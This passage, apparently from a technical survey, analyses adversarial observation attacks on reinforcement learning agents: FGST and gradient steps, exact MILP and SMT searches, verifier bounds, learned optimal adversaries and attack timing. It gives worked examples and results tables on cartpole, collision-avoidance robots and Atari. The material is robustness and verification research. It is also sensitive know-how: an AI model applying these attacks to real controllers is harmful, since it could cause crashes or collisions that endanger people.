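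Random sampling probably worked well because the problems are small. Cartpole has four inputs and mountain car has two, so a modest number of samples covers the allowed region fairly thoroughly. Sampling would do much worse on the 28,224 pixel values of an Atari agent, where random changes tend to cancel out. Having few inputs also makes gradient attacks harder. By Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, an attacker with four inputs must change each one far more than an attacker with thousands, and a linear approximation is less reliable over larger changes.

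Pattanaik and colleagues also attacked agents that computed Q-values with radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps centred on fixed points in the state space. These agents were more robust than those using deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described radial basis function networks as less vulnerable. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that deep networks are more fragile because they join many linear pieces, so a small change in state can produce a bad action.

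The attack was mainly meant for training. When the cart's mass or the pole's length changed, agents retrained under attack earned more reward than ordinary agents with the same training time. These tests changed only the physics, so they give little evidence of how the retrained agents cope with false observations.

### When one action is far ahead

With three or more actions, the two losses differ most when the agent strongly prefers one action. The untargeted gradient is

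∇L_b = Σⱼ pⱼ (∇Qⱼ − ∇Q_b), summed over every action j except b

The weights in the untargeted gradient add up to 1 − p_b, which approaches zero as the best action's share approaches 1. FGST's weights add up to 1 − p_t, which stays close to 1 because the worst action has almost no share. If an agent has two actions whose values are 5 apart, the untargeted gradient is about 148 times smaller than the targeted one.

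Aiming at the worst action changes which action the attack favours. Among the alternatives to the best action, the untargeted gradient gives the most weight to the second-best, so it tends to push the agent towards an action that may be nearly as good. FGST weighs the best action most heavily and compares it with the worst. The sign function discards differences in gradient size, since it turns any nonzero entry into a full step.

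Rounding can still spoil the untargeted step. In single-precision arithmetic, the best action's share becomes exactly 1 once its value is more than about 17 ahead. The standard calculation then drops the ∇Q_b term, so the attacker raises the other actions' values without trying to lower the best one's. Gaps of this size could occur in cartpole. With a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor of 0.99 that Pattanaik and colleagues used, a pole that stays up is worth as much as 100, and one about to fall is worth only a few points. The untargeted and targeted steps would then differ in the states where a wrong push does the most harm. FGST avoids this problem because its gradient keeps a weight close to 1 on both the best and worst actions.

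### When the values are close together

FGST is weaker when the softmax spreads probability across many actions. In the collision task, the best heading's softmax probability is at most e^1.25 (about 3.5) times the worst heading's, so FGST raises the worst heading's score relative to a broad average of all 11 headings rather than relative to the best one.

Aiming at the worst action can fail to change the agent's choice, as an invented example shows. An agent observes a single input s, whose true value is 0, and has 11 actions. The best is worth 1 + 2s, the worst is worth s, and the other nine are worth 0.5 whatever s is. At the true state, the softmax average of the slopes is about 0.35, less than the worst action's slope of 1, so FGST raises s. This raises the best action's value twice as fast as the worst's, so the agent keeps choosing the best action, however large the attack.

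If the attacker multiplies all the values by 10 before the softmax, the best action's share rises from 0.15 to 0.94, the average slope becomes about 1.9, and the attacker lowers s instead. Once the limit exceeds 0.25, the agent switches from its best action to one of the nine middling actions and loses half of the value it would have had. It doesn't switch to the worst action because lowering s also lowers that action's value, keeping it below the values of the middling actions. A tester who used only the unscaled formula would conclude that this agent is immune to false readings.

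### A loss on the gap itself

Cross-entropy is only one option. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the one-step attack with a general loss, into which the attacker puts either the right answer or a target decision, and mention cross-entropy as an example. An obvious alternative is the difference between the best and worst Q-values, Q_b − Q_t, with both actions fixed at the true state. It is closely related to the two losses already discussed:

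L_t − L_b = −log p_t + log p_b = Q_b − Q_t

The softmax denominators cancel, so lowering the gap is the same as combining the FGST and untargeted objectives with equal weight. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant scales this gradient without changing its signs, so the false observation no longer depends on the reward scale. The attack still takes a single backward pass.

The gap has a blind spot of its own, because it contains no third action. In the three-action example, the values at the true state are 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacks lead the agent to these actions:

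| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted step | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| FGST | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Step on the gap | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pattanaik and colleagues' attack, lengths up to ε | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The step on the gap raises action 3 above action 1, but it also raises action 2, which stays ahead. At an attack size of 0.3, FGST achieves nothing, while the untargeted step makes the agent lose 0.4 by its own estimate. At 0.6, the agent loses 0.5 under FGST and still 0.4 under the untargeted step. Which loss function does more harm therefore depends on the attack size, even for one agent in one state.

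A tester can try all three attacks: targeted, untargeted and gap. Two backward passes give the targeted and untargeted gradients, and their difference is the gradient of the gap. The tester can then run a forward pass on each of the three false observations and keep the one whose action has the lowest value at the true state. For this agent at a perturbation size of 0.3, that would turn FGST's failure into a loss of 0.4. Reaching action 3 at that size requires a shorter step in the second input, because no corner of the box leads to it.

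## Why not search for the worst observation exactly?

In the three-action example with an attack size of 0.3, some points in the box lead the agent to its worst action, but no corner does. An attacker with more time than FGST takes could search the whole box. Everett and colleagues use FGST because the set of worst observations "could be computationally intensive to compute and/or empty". The amount of computation depends heavily on the network, and the small networks in their tests require less than the phrase suggests.

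### The search as a list of inequalities

Let *t* be the nominally worst action. The exact adversary needs an observation s that satisfies

|sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i

Qₜ(s) ≥ Qⱼ(s) for every action j

The limits keep *s* inside the box, and the comparisons ensure that the agent chooses *t*. This is a feasibility problem, so any observation that meets all the conditions is a solution. Checking a candidate takes one forward pass, but finding one that meets the conditions can take far longer.

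If the network is linear across the box, every condition is a linear inequality, and the attacker has a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. It helps to add a margin m, the amount by which the target's value exceeds that of its strongest rival:

maximise m, subject to Qₜ(s) − Qⱼ(s) ≥ m for every action j other than t, with s in the box

An attack exists if the largest m is above zero. At exactly zero, the target action ties with another action, and the outcome depends on how the agent's software breaks ties. Unlike with FGST's loss, the best observation under the margin does not depend on the scale of the rewards. In the collision task, this program would have three variables (the pedestrian's two coordinates and m) and ten comparisons.

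In the three-action example, action 3 is at least level with action 1 where 2s₁ − s₂ ≥ 0.5, and with action 2 where s₁ + s₂ ≥ 0.05. Raising s₁ helps with both, so the attacker sets it to ε. That leaves a range for s₂:

0.05 − ε ≤ s₂ ≤ 2ε − 0.5

The two ends meet when 3ε = 0.55, so the smallest workable attack size is about 0.183. The only solution at that size is (0.183, −0.133), where all three actions are worth 0.867. At any larger size, action 3 can be strictly best.

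No smaller ε works. Two thirds of Q₁ plus one third of Q₂ equals 0.867 at every observation, because the s₂ terms cancel. At least one of Q₁ and Q₂ is therefore always 0.867 or more, while Q₃ cannot exceed 0.5 + 2ε. Linear programming software produces proofs like this as a by-product of its search.

At ε = 0.3, with s₁ at its limit, the attack succeeds for any s₂ from −0.25 to 0.10. FGST sets s₂ to 0.3, which is too high. An s₂ of −0.3, at the other corner, is too low, and action 2 wins there. The linear program returns an s₂ of −0.133, on a face of the box, with a margin of 0.233. The successful observations form a triangle covering about 6% of the box, so a hundred random guesses would almost certainly include one. FGST succeeds only once ε reaches 0.5, nearly three times the smallest ε that works.

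### Networks that bend inside the box

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is on when its input is positive, and outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once the attacker fixes which units are on, the network is linear again. Some units stay on or stay off throughout the box. Everett and colleagues call a unit "undecided" if its input can have either sign there. Each undecided unit doubles the number of on/off patterns that the attacker may have to consider.

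The direct approach is to solve one linear program per pattern, with an extra inequality for each undecided unit to keep s in the region where the pattern holds. Ten undecided units give at most 1,024 programs, and fifty give at most about 10¹⁵. Many patterns occur nowhere in the box, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones.

A mixed-integer linear program puts all the patterns into one problem. Suppose an undecided unit has input z, which ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, and output y. The program adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

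y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The inequalities force y to equal z if a is 1 and to be zero if a is 0. The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every a take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program whose best margin is at least as large as the true best margin. If this margin is negative, no attack exists. Otherwise the solver splits the problem in two, with one unit fixed on in one half and off in the other, and treats each half in the same way, dropping any branch whose best margin is negative.

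Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search the patterns by assuming a status for some of the units and using a linear solver to check whether any observation fits. If none does, they record the conflicting combination and never try it again.

Given enough time and ignoring rounding errors, both kinds of solver either return an observation that works or prove that none exists. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes verification from attack by whether the method must supply a guarantee with its answer. When FGST fails, the tester learns only that one particular observation doesn't work.

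### How hard the problem is in general

Finding the exact range of a ReLU network's outputs over a box is NP-complete. Both FGST papers credit this result to Katz and colleagues, who introduced the SMT solver Reluplex in 2017, and to Weng and colleagues, who published a fast bounding method in 2018. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds answers quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

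Some of the test networks in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, illustrate the difficulty. Each network encodes a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Solving the formula means determining whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the ReLU max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) detects a broken clause, because it equals 1 if x₃ is true and the other two are false, and 0 otherwise. Two more units per variable can penalise any input strictly between 0 and 1. Searching the box from 0 to 1 for an input with no broken clauses and no penalty is then the same as solving the formula. The attacker's problem has the same form, with a box of inputs and inequalities on the outputs.

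NP-completeness concerns the worst case as networks and their inputs grow. It does not make any particular small network hard to search.

### The networks that FGST attacked

The cartpole network of Everett and colleagues has two hidden layers of four units, so it has at most 256 on/off patterns. Solving a small linear program for every pattern at each of 40,000 time steps would take about 10 million programs, or less than three hours on one processor at an assumed millisecond each. The actual time would probably be much lower, because most units should stay either on or off throughout a small box of observations.

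In the collision task, the network has two hidden layers of 64 units, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, conceivable patterns. The attacker can reach only a small fraction of them because it can change only two inputs, the coordinates of the pedestrian's reported position. Each first-layer unit switches along a straight line in the plane of those coordinates, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. Within each piece, the second-layer units also switch along straight lines, which cut it into at most 2,081 smaller pieces. The whole plane therefore holds at most about 4.3 million patterns, and a box less than half a metre wide should hold far fewer.

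Sampling is simpler still. Everett and colleagues "exhaustively sample" the Q-values over the pedestrian's possible positions to draw a figure, and an attacker could do the same. A one-centimetre grid over the box for an attack size of 0.23 metres has 47 × 47 = 2,209 points. At 0.30 milliseconds per forward pass, the grid takes about two thirds of a second, and much less if the computer processes many points at once. The grid can't prove that no attack works, because it could miss a small region between its points, but it would find any region that contains a one-centimetre square aligned with the grid.

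The same spacing in four dimensions, as in cartpole, would need 4.9 million points per time step. A grid is impractical for Pong, which has 28,224 inputs, and the standard Pong network has about 21,600 ReLUs. For Pong, Everett and colleagues replaced FGST with an attacker that moves the ball's pixels down by a limited distance. CARRL then runs the network on every possible ball position at once. This search is also exact, but it covers at most eight positions in their strongest setting.

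Exact search is slow mostly because a tester must repeat it at every time step of every episode, for every attack size and defence setting. At one second per search, 40,000 steps take about 11 hours. Results for one attack size can rarely be reused for another, because the two runs visit different states once the agent acts differently in one of them.

Lütjens and colleagues argue that exact verification is currently infeasible to run online on a robot. This is a good reason for a defence to avoid it, since the robot needs an answer before its next move. The argument is weaker for the attack, because a tester can pause the simulation. They could probably have used the exact adversary for both tasks where they used FGST.

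### Fast bounds that can rule out an attack

A relaxation gives up the exact answer in exchange for speed. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines:

(u / (u − l)) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (u / (u − l)) · (z − l)

For a unit whose input ranges from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). The upper line meets the true output at both ends of the range. The lower line meets the true output only at z = 0 and falls to −0.75 at the left end, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

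These lines come from Fast-Lin, the method by Weng and colleagues that CARRL adapts. Everett and colleagues first compute a range for every unit's input, layer by layer, to find which units are undecided. They then replace the undecided units with lines and multiply the weight matrices, which gives one linear function below each Q-value and another above it. The signs of a linear function's slopes determine where in a box it reaches its minimum and maximum, as in FGST.

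If some action's guaranteed minimum is higher than the target's guaranteed maximum, the agent cannot choose the target anywhere in the box, which proves that no attack exists. In the three-action example, Q₁ is at least 1 − ε and Q₃ is at most 0.5 + 2ε, which rules out action 3 for attack sizes below about 0.167. Between 0.167 and 0.183 there is still no attack, but comparing the bounds does not prove it. Action 3 overtakes action 1 in one part of the box and action 2 in another, but never both at the same point. The example's network is linear, so this gap comes entirely from comparing actions in pairs. In a network with undecided units, the enclosing lines make the bounds looser still.

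An inconclusive bound doesn't show the attacker which observation to use. The point in the box where the bound is weakest is a sensible candidate, but it is found using the relaxed network, so the attacker has to test it on the real one.

The bounds are quick to compute. Everett and colleagues measured a forward pass with bounds at 0.68 milliseconds in cartpole and 1.85 milliseconds in the collision task, about three and six times as long as a plain pass, respectively. Lütjens and colleagues report that Fast-Lin is 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact verification on small networks, with bounds within 10% of the true ones.

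That accuracy does not hold for every box. In one collision scene with a large box, the lowest sampled value of the sharpest right turn was 0.3, while the guaranteed bound was 0.16, a considerable gap on a scale from −0.25 to 1. Wider boxes leave more units undecided and push those units' two lines further apart. Everett and colleagues also tried a slower relaxation that solves a full linear program. For robustness settings below 0.1, it led to the same action as Fast-Lin on more than 99% of time steps, so the extra computation gave the defence almost no benefit on this task.

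### What verifiers could do in 2025 and 2026

Current verifiers combine the two approaches, using fast bounds to prune the branches of an exact search. Their developers compare them in a yearly contest, most recently described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each question in the contest consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The questions vary enormously in size:

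| Test set | Size of network | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 128 hidden units | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 hidden units | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 1,750 hidden units | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
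| ImageNet photos (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | up to about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average |

These are caps, not measured solving times, and a tool that reaches the cap gets no points for that question. The contest also limits most test sets to six hours in total, which is why the cap for ACAS Xu is 116 seconds per question.

ACAS Xu is the system most similar to the collision-avoidance robot. Its 45 networks take in five numbers about two aircraft and choose one of five turn advisories. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The robot's network has fewer than half as many hidden units, and an attacker can change only two of its inputs, so each search should be easier. But if episodes lasted 50 steps, the 500 episodes behind each collision result would need 25,000 searches, which would take about 34 days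 at 116 seconds each.

The larger entries in the table are less informative about a network that plays Atari games. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with the same kind of bounds that verifiers use, which tends to make a network easier to verify. A DQN trained only for reward doesn't have this advantage. However, the test set excludes questions that simple bounds could settle, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

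α,β-CROWN won the contest in both 2025 and 2026. It replaces Fast-Lin's fixed lower line with one whose slope it adjusts for each unit, and it runs many branches at once on a graphics processor. Its developers continue to reduce the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) discards parts of the input box that the bounds have already settled. In the 2025 contest report, the α,β-CROWN team estimated that this method cut running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers. Davis et al. (2026) sped up both α,β-CROWN and another verifier, Marabou, by testing the effect of possible splits before choosing one.

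Verifiers can also be wrong. One of the contest's test sets, SoundnessBench, contains only problems that have a counterexample, some of them deliberately hard for gradient attacks to find, so a tool that reports a proof on one probably has a bug. Ladner and colleagues tightened the checks on counterexamples in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run it through the network again in a fixed software environment. A tester would benefit from the same checks, because an observation that barely gives the target the highest value in the solver's arithmetic may not do so in the agent's.

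The entry SuperSimple, which came ninth of 13, first looks for a counterexample with a multi-step gradient attack, then uses fast bounds to try to prove that none exists, and answers "unknown" if neither step succeeds. Someone testing an agent could similarly start with FGST and a forward pass to check the result, then use bounds to rule out states where no attack is possible, and run the exact solver only on the states that remain.

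### When no observation leads to the worst action

An exact solver may well report that the set is empty. The definition of the exact adversary gives no guidance in that case. A sensible substitute is the reachable action with the lowest value. The attacker looks for the observation that minimises

Q(s₀, a(s)), where a(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a), with s in the box

This adversary picks the nominally worst action whenever that action is reachable, so it agrees with the exact adversary wherever the exact adversary has a solution.

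An attacker can find this action by ranking all the actions by their value at the true state and solving the feasibility problem for each, starting from the lowest, until one has a solution. The search always ends, because the true observation leads to the agent's preferred action. The collision task has 11 headings, so the attacker needs at most ten searches per time step, and fast bounds could rule out some headings first. An attacker who samples observations on a grid does not need the ranking, since each forward pass gives the action the agent would take and the attacker keeps the lowest-valued one.

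For the agent with three actions, whose values at the true state are 1, 0.6 and 0.5, the results are:

| Attack size | Lowest-valued reachable action | Value lost | Action under FGST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.133 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.133 to 0.183 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.183 to 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Above 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

Between 0.133 and 0.183, no attack exists under the strict definition, yet the agent can lose 0.4 by its own estimate, four fifths of the maximum possible loss in this state. Pattanaik and colleagues sample steps and keep the one whose action has the lowest value, which approximates this search with less computation.

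## Is the action with the lowest value the most damaging one?

Even an exact search targets the action that the agent's own network rates lowest, which may not be the most damaging one. The network may have learned inaccurate Q-values. Even correct Q-values assume that nobody interferes with the agent after the current step, but an attacker will usually interfere at later steps too.

### When the second-best action is a trap

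An invented example, in which an agent has three actions, shows the effect of the second assumption. Action A ends the episode with a reward of 3, and action C ends it with −1. Action B leads to another state, where the agent can collect either 2 or −10 and would naturally choose 2. There is no discounting, and the box of allowed observations is large enough for the adversary to trigger any action in either state.

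| Action | Q-value | Value if the attacker also strikes in the next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −10 |
| C | −1 | −1 |

FGST targets C. If the step works, the agent gets −1 instead of 3 and loses 4. An attacker who plans ahead first triggers B, which by the agent's estimate barely reduces its return, and then triggers the action that gives −10, so the agent loses 13. FGST would also target that action in the later state, but it never leads the agent there.

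Planning helps the adversary only if the later attack is likely enough to work. If it works with probability p, the agent's expected return after B is 2 − 12p, which is lower than C's −1 when p exceeds one quarter. If it can never work, because the box in the later state is too small, triggering B lowers the agent's return by only 1, and FGST's target is more damaging. The most damaging action therefore depends on the attack size in states the agent has not yet reached.

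*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar two-stage example to prove the general result that an attacker who perfectly maximises the probability of the lowest-valued action at every step can still be weaker than the best attacker. The paper also considers redefining the worst action by its value under the worst possible policy. This would wrongly treat the −10 as available even when the box rules it out. A further counterexample covers agents that sample actions from their policies. With the rewards above, moving 0.1 of probability to C lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.4 if it comes from A, but by only 0.3 if it comes from an action worth 2. An attacker who looks only at C's probability cannot distinguish these cases.

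### Errors in the learned ranking

During training, a DQN mostly takes the action it rates highest and tries others on a small share of steps, so it has the least experience with the actions that FGST targets. Ranking two bad actions in the wrong order also doesn't lower the agent's score, since it would take neither. Attacks then push the agent into states it rarely visited in training, where the values the attacker uses to choose the next target are less reliable.

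The network may also estimate something other than the score a tester reports. Sun and colleagues trained their Atari agents with every reward clipped to between −1 and 1, a common way to stabilise learning. The resulting Q-values largely don't reflect the size of each reward, so the action with the lowest Q-value may not be the one that loses the most points.

Errors in the network's value estimates can accidentally help the attacker. If the network wrongly rated B at −2, FGST would target B, and on the next step it would target the action worth −10.

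A tester with a simulator can measure each action's value instead of relying on the network's estimates. Starting from the true state each time, the tester forces one action, lets the agent continue undisturbed and records the total reward. In the collision task, testing all 11 headings takes 550 forward passes per state if episodes last 50 steps. That is about 0.17 seconds at the speed Everett and colleagues measured, plus the simulator's own time and any repeats needed if the pedestrian moves unpredictably.

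This removes the learning error but keeps the assumption of an undisturbed future. The tester can weaken that assumption by leaving FGST on during the simulated continuations. In the example, the three results are then 3, −10 and −1, and the attacker correctly chooses B. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, guarantees that an attacker who acts on such values does at least as much harm as FGST alone, provided that the box allows the forced actions and the averages are accurate.

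### The attacker's own decision problem

Repeating this improvement until nothing changes gives the best attack, at least in a small environment. This works because the agent no longer learns, so its policy is part of the attacker's environment and the attacker has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) writes this problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The attacker's state is the true state, and its action is the choice of a false observation. The environment then changes according to what the agent does, and the attacker receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed.

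Let W(s) be the total reward the agent can still expect under the best attack. For an agent with a deterministic policy π, it satisfies

W(s) = min over s̃ in B(s, ε_adv) of [ r(s, π(s̃)) + γ E[W(s′)] ]

where s̃ is the false observation, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The term in brackets is a Q-value for an agent that remains under attack. Russo and Proutiere point out that it depends on the false observation only through the action it triggers, so the attacker needs one value per action and not one per observation. FGST uses the same list of actions with the undisturbed values in place of the attacked ones.

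Zhang and colleagues had named the broader setting the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that for a fixed policy an optimal adversary exists and lowers the agent's reward to its true worst case. By the standard theory, the attacker needs no memory, and one attack is best from every starting state. If the agent also adapts to the attack, however, it sees only altered reports of the state and, as Russo and Proutiere note, generally needs memory to respond well.

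To solve the equation, the attacker must know which actions the box allows in each state and what each action does in the environment. FGST uses neither. In a small known environment, the attacker can compute W directly. Russo and Proutiere did this for a 6 by 6 grid in which the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches one of two corners, and the attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The optimal attack kept the agent wandering forever from most starting cells. An attack aimed at the lowest Q-value did the same from all but one of those cells, whereas an untargeted attack let the agent reach a corner from many of them, after up to 11 steps. Planning adds little in this grid, probably because moving the agent away from the goal at every step is already close to the best plan.

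Most environments are too large for this, so the attacker has to learn from simulated episodes. Choosing the false observation is the hard part, because against an Atari agent the attacker has to pick 28,224 numbers at every step.

### Training an attacker

Russo and Proutiere trained their attacker with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. The attacker's network takes the true state and outputs the change to the observation, and its last layer shrinks the change to the allowed size. The attacker needs only the states and rewards, not the agent's weights.

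When the agent's weights are available, Russo and Proutiere speed up the attacker's learning with nearly the same gradient that FGST uses. At randomly chosen steps, the attacker explores partly in the direction that makes the agent's least likely action more likely. Following this direction all the time would make the attacker learn to minimise the undisturbed values again. On mountain car, where each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, the agent scored −103.4 undisturbed and −134.6 under a gradient attack towards the lowest-valued action. A learned attacker lowered the score to −163.2 with random exploration and to −173.6 with gradient-guided exploration, although they warn that the improvement depends heavily on the settings.

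Zhang and Chen train their adversary similarly, treating the agent and environment together as a black box. Sun and colleagues instead split the attacker in two, in a method called Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD). A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, selects a target, and an "actor" computes the false observation that pushes the agent towards it. Against a DQN, the target is one of the agent's actions, so in Pong the director chooses among only six options.

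The actor takes a single sign step of full size, so this attack is very close to FGST, except that its target is learned and its loss is the gap between the target's share and the highest share among the other actions. The director's reward depends on the action the agent actually takes, so the director also learns which targets one step can reach. In the earlier example with three actions and an attack size of 0.3, a director would learn to choose action 2, which one step can reach, rather than action 3, where FGST's step fails. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director gives an optimal attack if the actor solves its own problem exactly, but one sign step does not always do that.

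### Results at equal attack size

Sun and colleagues attacked DQN agents in seven Atari games. Within each game, every attack had the same limit on how much it could change a pixel. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and each score is an average over 1,000 episodes.

| Game | Limit | No attack | Untargeted, one step | Lowest Q-value, 10 iterations | Zhang and Chen's learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
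| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD did the most damage in every game, and in Pong it forced the lowest possible score. Its margin over the best other attack was sometimes small. In Seaquest, an untargeted attack with ten iterations and momentum left the agent with 2,337 points. Zhang and Chen's adversary has an objective that is also optimal in theory, but after the same number of training steps it did hardly more damage than random noise. An attacker that must learn to output whole images apparently needs far more training.

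The comparison leaves out FGST, but it includes a similar attack, based on Pattanaik and colleagues' method, that targets the action with the lowest Q-value. This attack did less damage than a single untargeted step in six of the seven games, whereas Pattanaik and colleagues had found the opposite on cartpole and mountain car. At such small limits, the box may often contain no observation that triggers the lowest-valued action, while an untargeted attack can reach almost any other action. Clipped rewards and errors in the Q-values may also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. PA-AD's success with one gradient step per observation suggests that the choice of target matters a great deal, though its loss function also differs.

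On small problems, learned attackers do better. Russo and Proutiere compared theirs with Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient attack, limiting perturbations to a Euclidean distance of 0.05. The gradient attack reduced a DQN's reward by about 6% on cartpole and 15% on mountain car, while the learned attack reduced it by 16% and 50%. The learned attacker was tested on the same policy it had trained on. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, lost less under both attacks. On mountain car, they lost 8% to the gradient attack and 17% to the learned one.

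For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced the screen by hand to four numbers that locate the ball and the two paddles. The attacker could shift one of these numbers by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the attacker lowered the agent's score from the best to nearly the worst. The approach requires someone who knows which features matter, and a tester who built the environment usually does.

### Choosing the moment

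FGST computes a new false observation at every step, and the limits in the box don't restrict how often the attacker may attack. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would rather attack rarely. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another, because a wrong choice should matter then. In five Atari games, this reduced the reward of DQN and A3C agents as much as attacking at every step did, with a quarter as many attacks.

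Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, use the agent's value function, which estimates future reward from the current state, and attack when the value is above a threshold. They needed to alter only a fraction of the frames, and did more damage than unguided attacks at a similar frequency. Timing attacks by value can give different results from timing them by how strongly the agent prefers one action over another. When a cartpole's pole is perfectly upright, the state has a high value, but the agent's preference is weak because a push in either direction is harmless at that moment.

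Both rules are as short-sighted as FGST's choice of target. In the trap example, the best and worst Q-values differ by 4 at the start and by 12 in the later state. An attacker who waits for a gap above 5 never attacks, because the undisturbed agent takes A, which ends the episode.

Lin and colleagues' other tactic, the enchanting attack, avoids this problem. The attacker chooses a state to lure the agent into, uses a learned model that predicts future states to plan a sequence of actions leading there, and computes a false observation for each action. The agent reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time. The attacker still has to know which state to choose. The Critical Point Attack (2020), described in Schott and colleagues' survey, addresses this by predicting the agent's future states and actions and estimating the damage from each possible plan. The survey also covers a 2025 method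 by Fan et al., separate from the 2026 attack on driving controllers, that combines well-timed attacks with less computation to stay hidden.

### Agents that output probabilities

Many agents have no Q-values. Instead, a policy network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out well. The attacker can target the least likely action, but that action need not be the most damaging. For example, a robot might give its best heading a probability of 0.97, a heading that hits a pedestrian 0.02, and a long detour 0.01. The attacker would then target the detour, even though hitting the pedestrian is worse. Training has lowered the probability of both bad headings, and their order may depend only on how often the robot happened to try each one.

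*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) describes an attack that doesn't need action values. The attacker pushes the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from the undisturbed ones, as measured by cross-entropy. The paper proves that this is equivalent to minimising the expected Q-value if the policy is optimal. Ordinary optimality may not be enough, because an optimal policy can give its best action a probability of 1 and all others 0, which doesn't rank the others. If training adds a bonus for randomness, the probabilities rank the actions by value, because the best policy then makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value, including the bonus.

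An attacker who lacks action values can learn them. Zhang and colleagues' Robust SARSA attack trains a new Q-network on the agent's recorded behaviour, keeping it stable under small changes, and then chooses perturbations that minimise the network's values. SARSA is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of the policy an agent follows. A tester who distrusts a DQN's own values could replace them in the same way.

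Some policy agents have a critic, a network that estimates the value of a state but not of each action. Schott and colleagues describe a 2022 attack that shifts the observation to lower the critic's estimate. They present it as a low-compute substitute for a trained adversary, because it takes one backward pass. But the critic is estimating the value of the state shown in the false observation, while the agent is still in the true state. For example, a false observation of a pedestrian straight ahead would lower the critic's estimate, and the robot would then steer around somebody who isn't there, perhaps without losing any reward.

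### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so there is no list of actions to rank and no softmax share to raise. An agent trained with DDPG has one network that outputs the action, π(s), and a critic that takes a state and an action and returns the value. Pattanaik and colleagues use this critic as the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for the observation s that minimises Q(s₀, π(s)), with the true state s₀ held fixed in the critic, and the gradient is

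∇ₛ Q(s₀, π(s)) = J(s)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(s₀, a), at a = π(s)

where J(s) contains the slopes of the action with respect to each input.

A single gradient step from the true state can fail because training moves π(s₀) towards the action with the highest critic value, where the slope ∇ₐQ is zero. If Q(s₀, a) = 1 − a², π(s) = s and s₀ = 0, the gradient is zero and the sign formula returns the true state, although a shift of ε in either direction would lower the value by ε². In a real network the slope would be small but not zero, and the signs would largely reflect the critic's errors.

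Aiming at a target solves the problem. The attacker picks the action with the lowest critic value, such as a = 1 at the end of a range from −1 to 1, and takes a step that reduces the distance between π(s) and that target. This distance has a nonzero slope at s₀, so the step in the example produces a shift of ε. PA-AD uses the same distance for continuous actions, and its director chooses the target. However, the critic's values at the ends of the range may be inaccurate if the agent rarely took such extreme actions in training.

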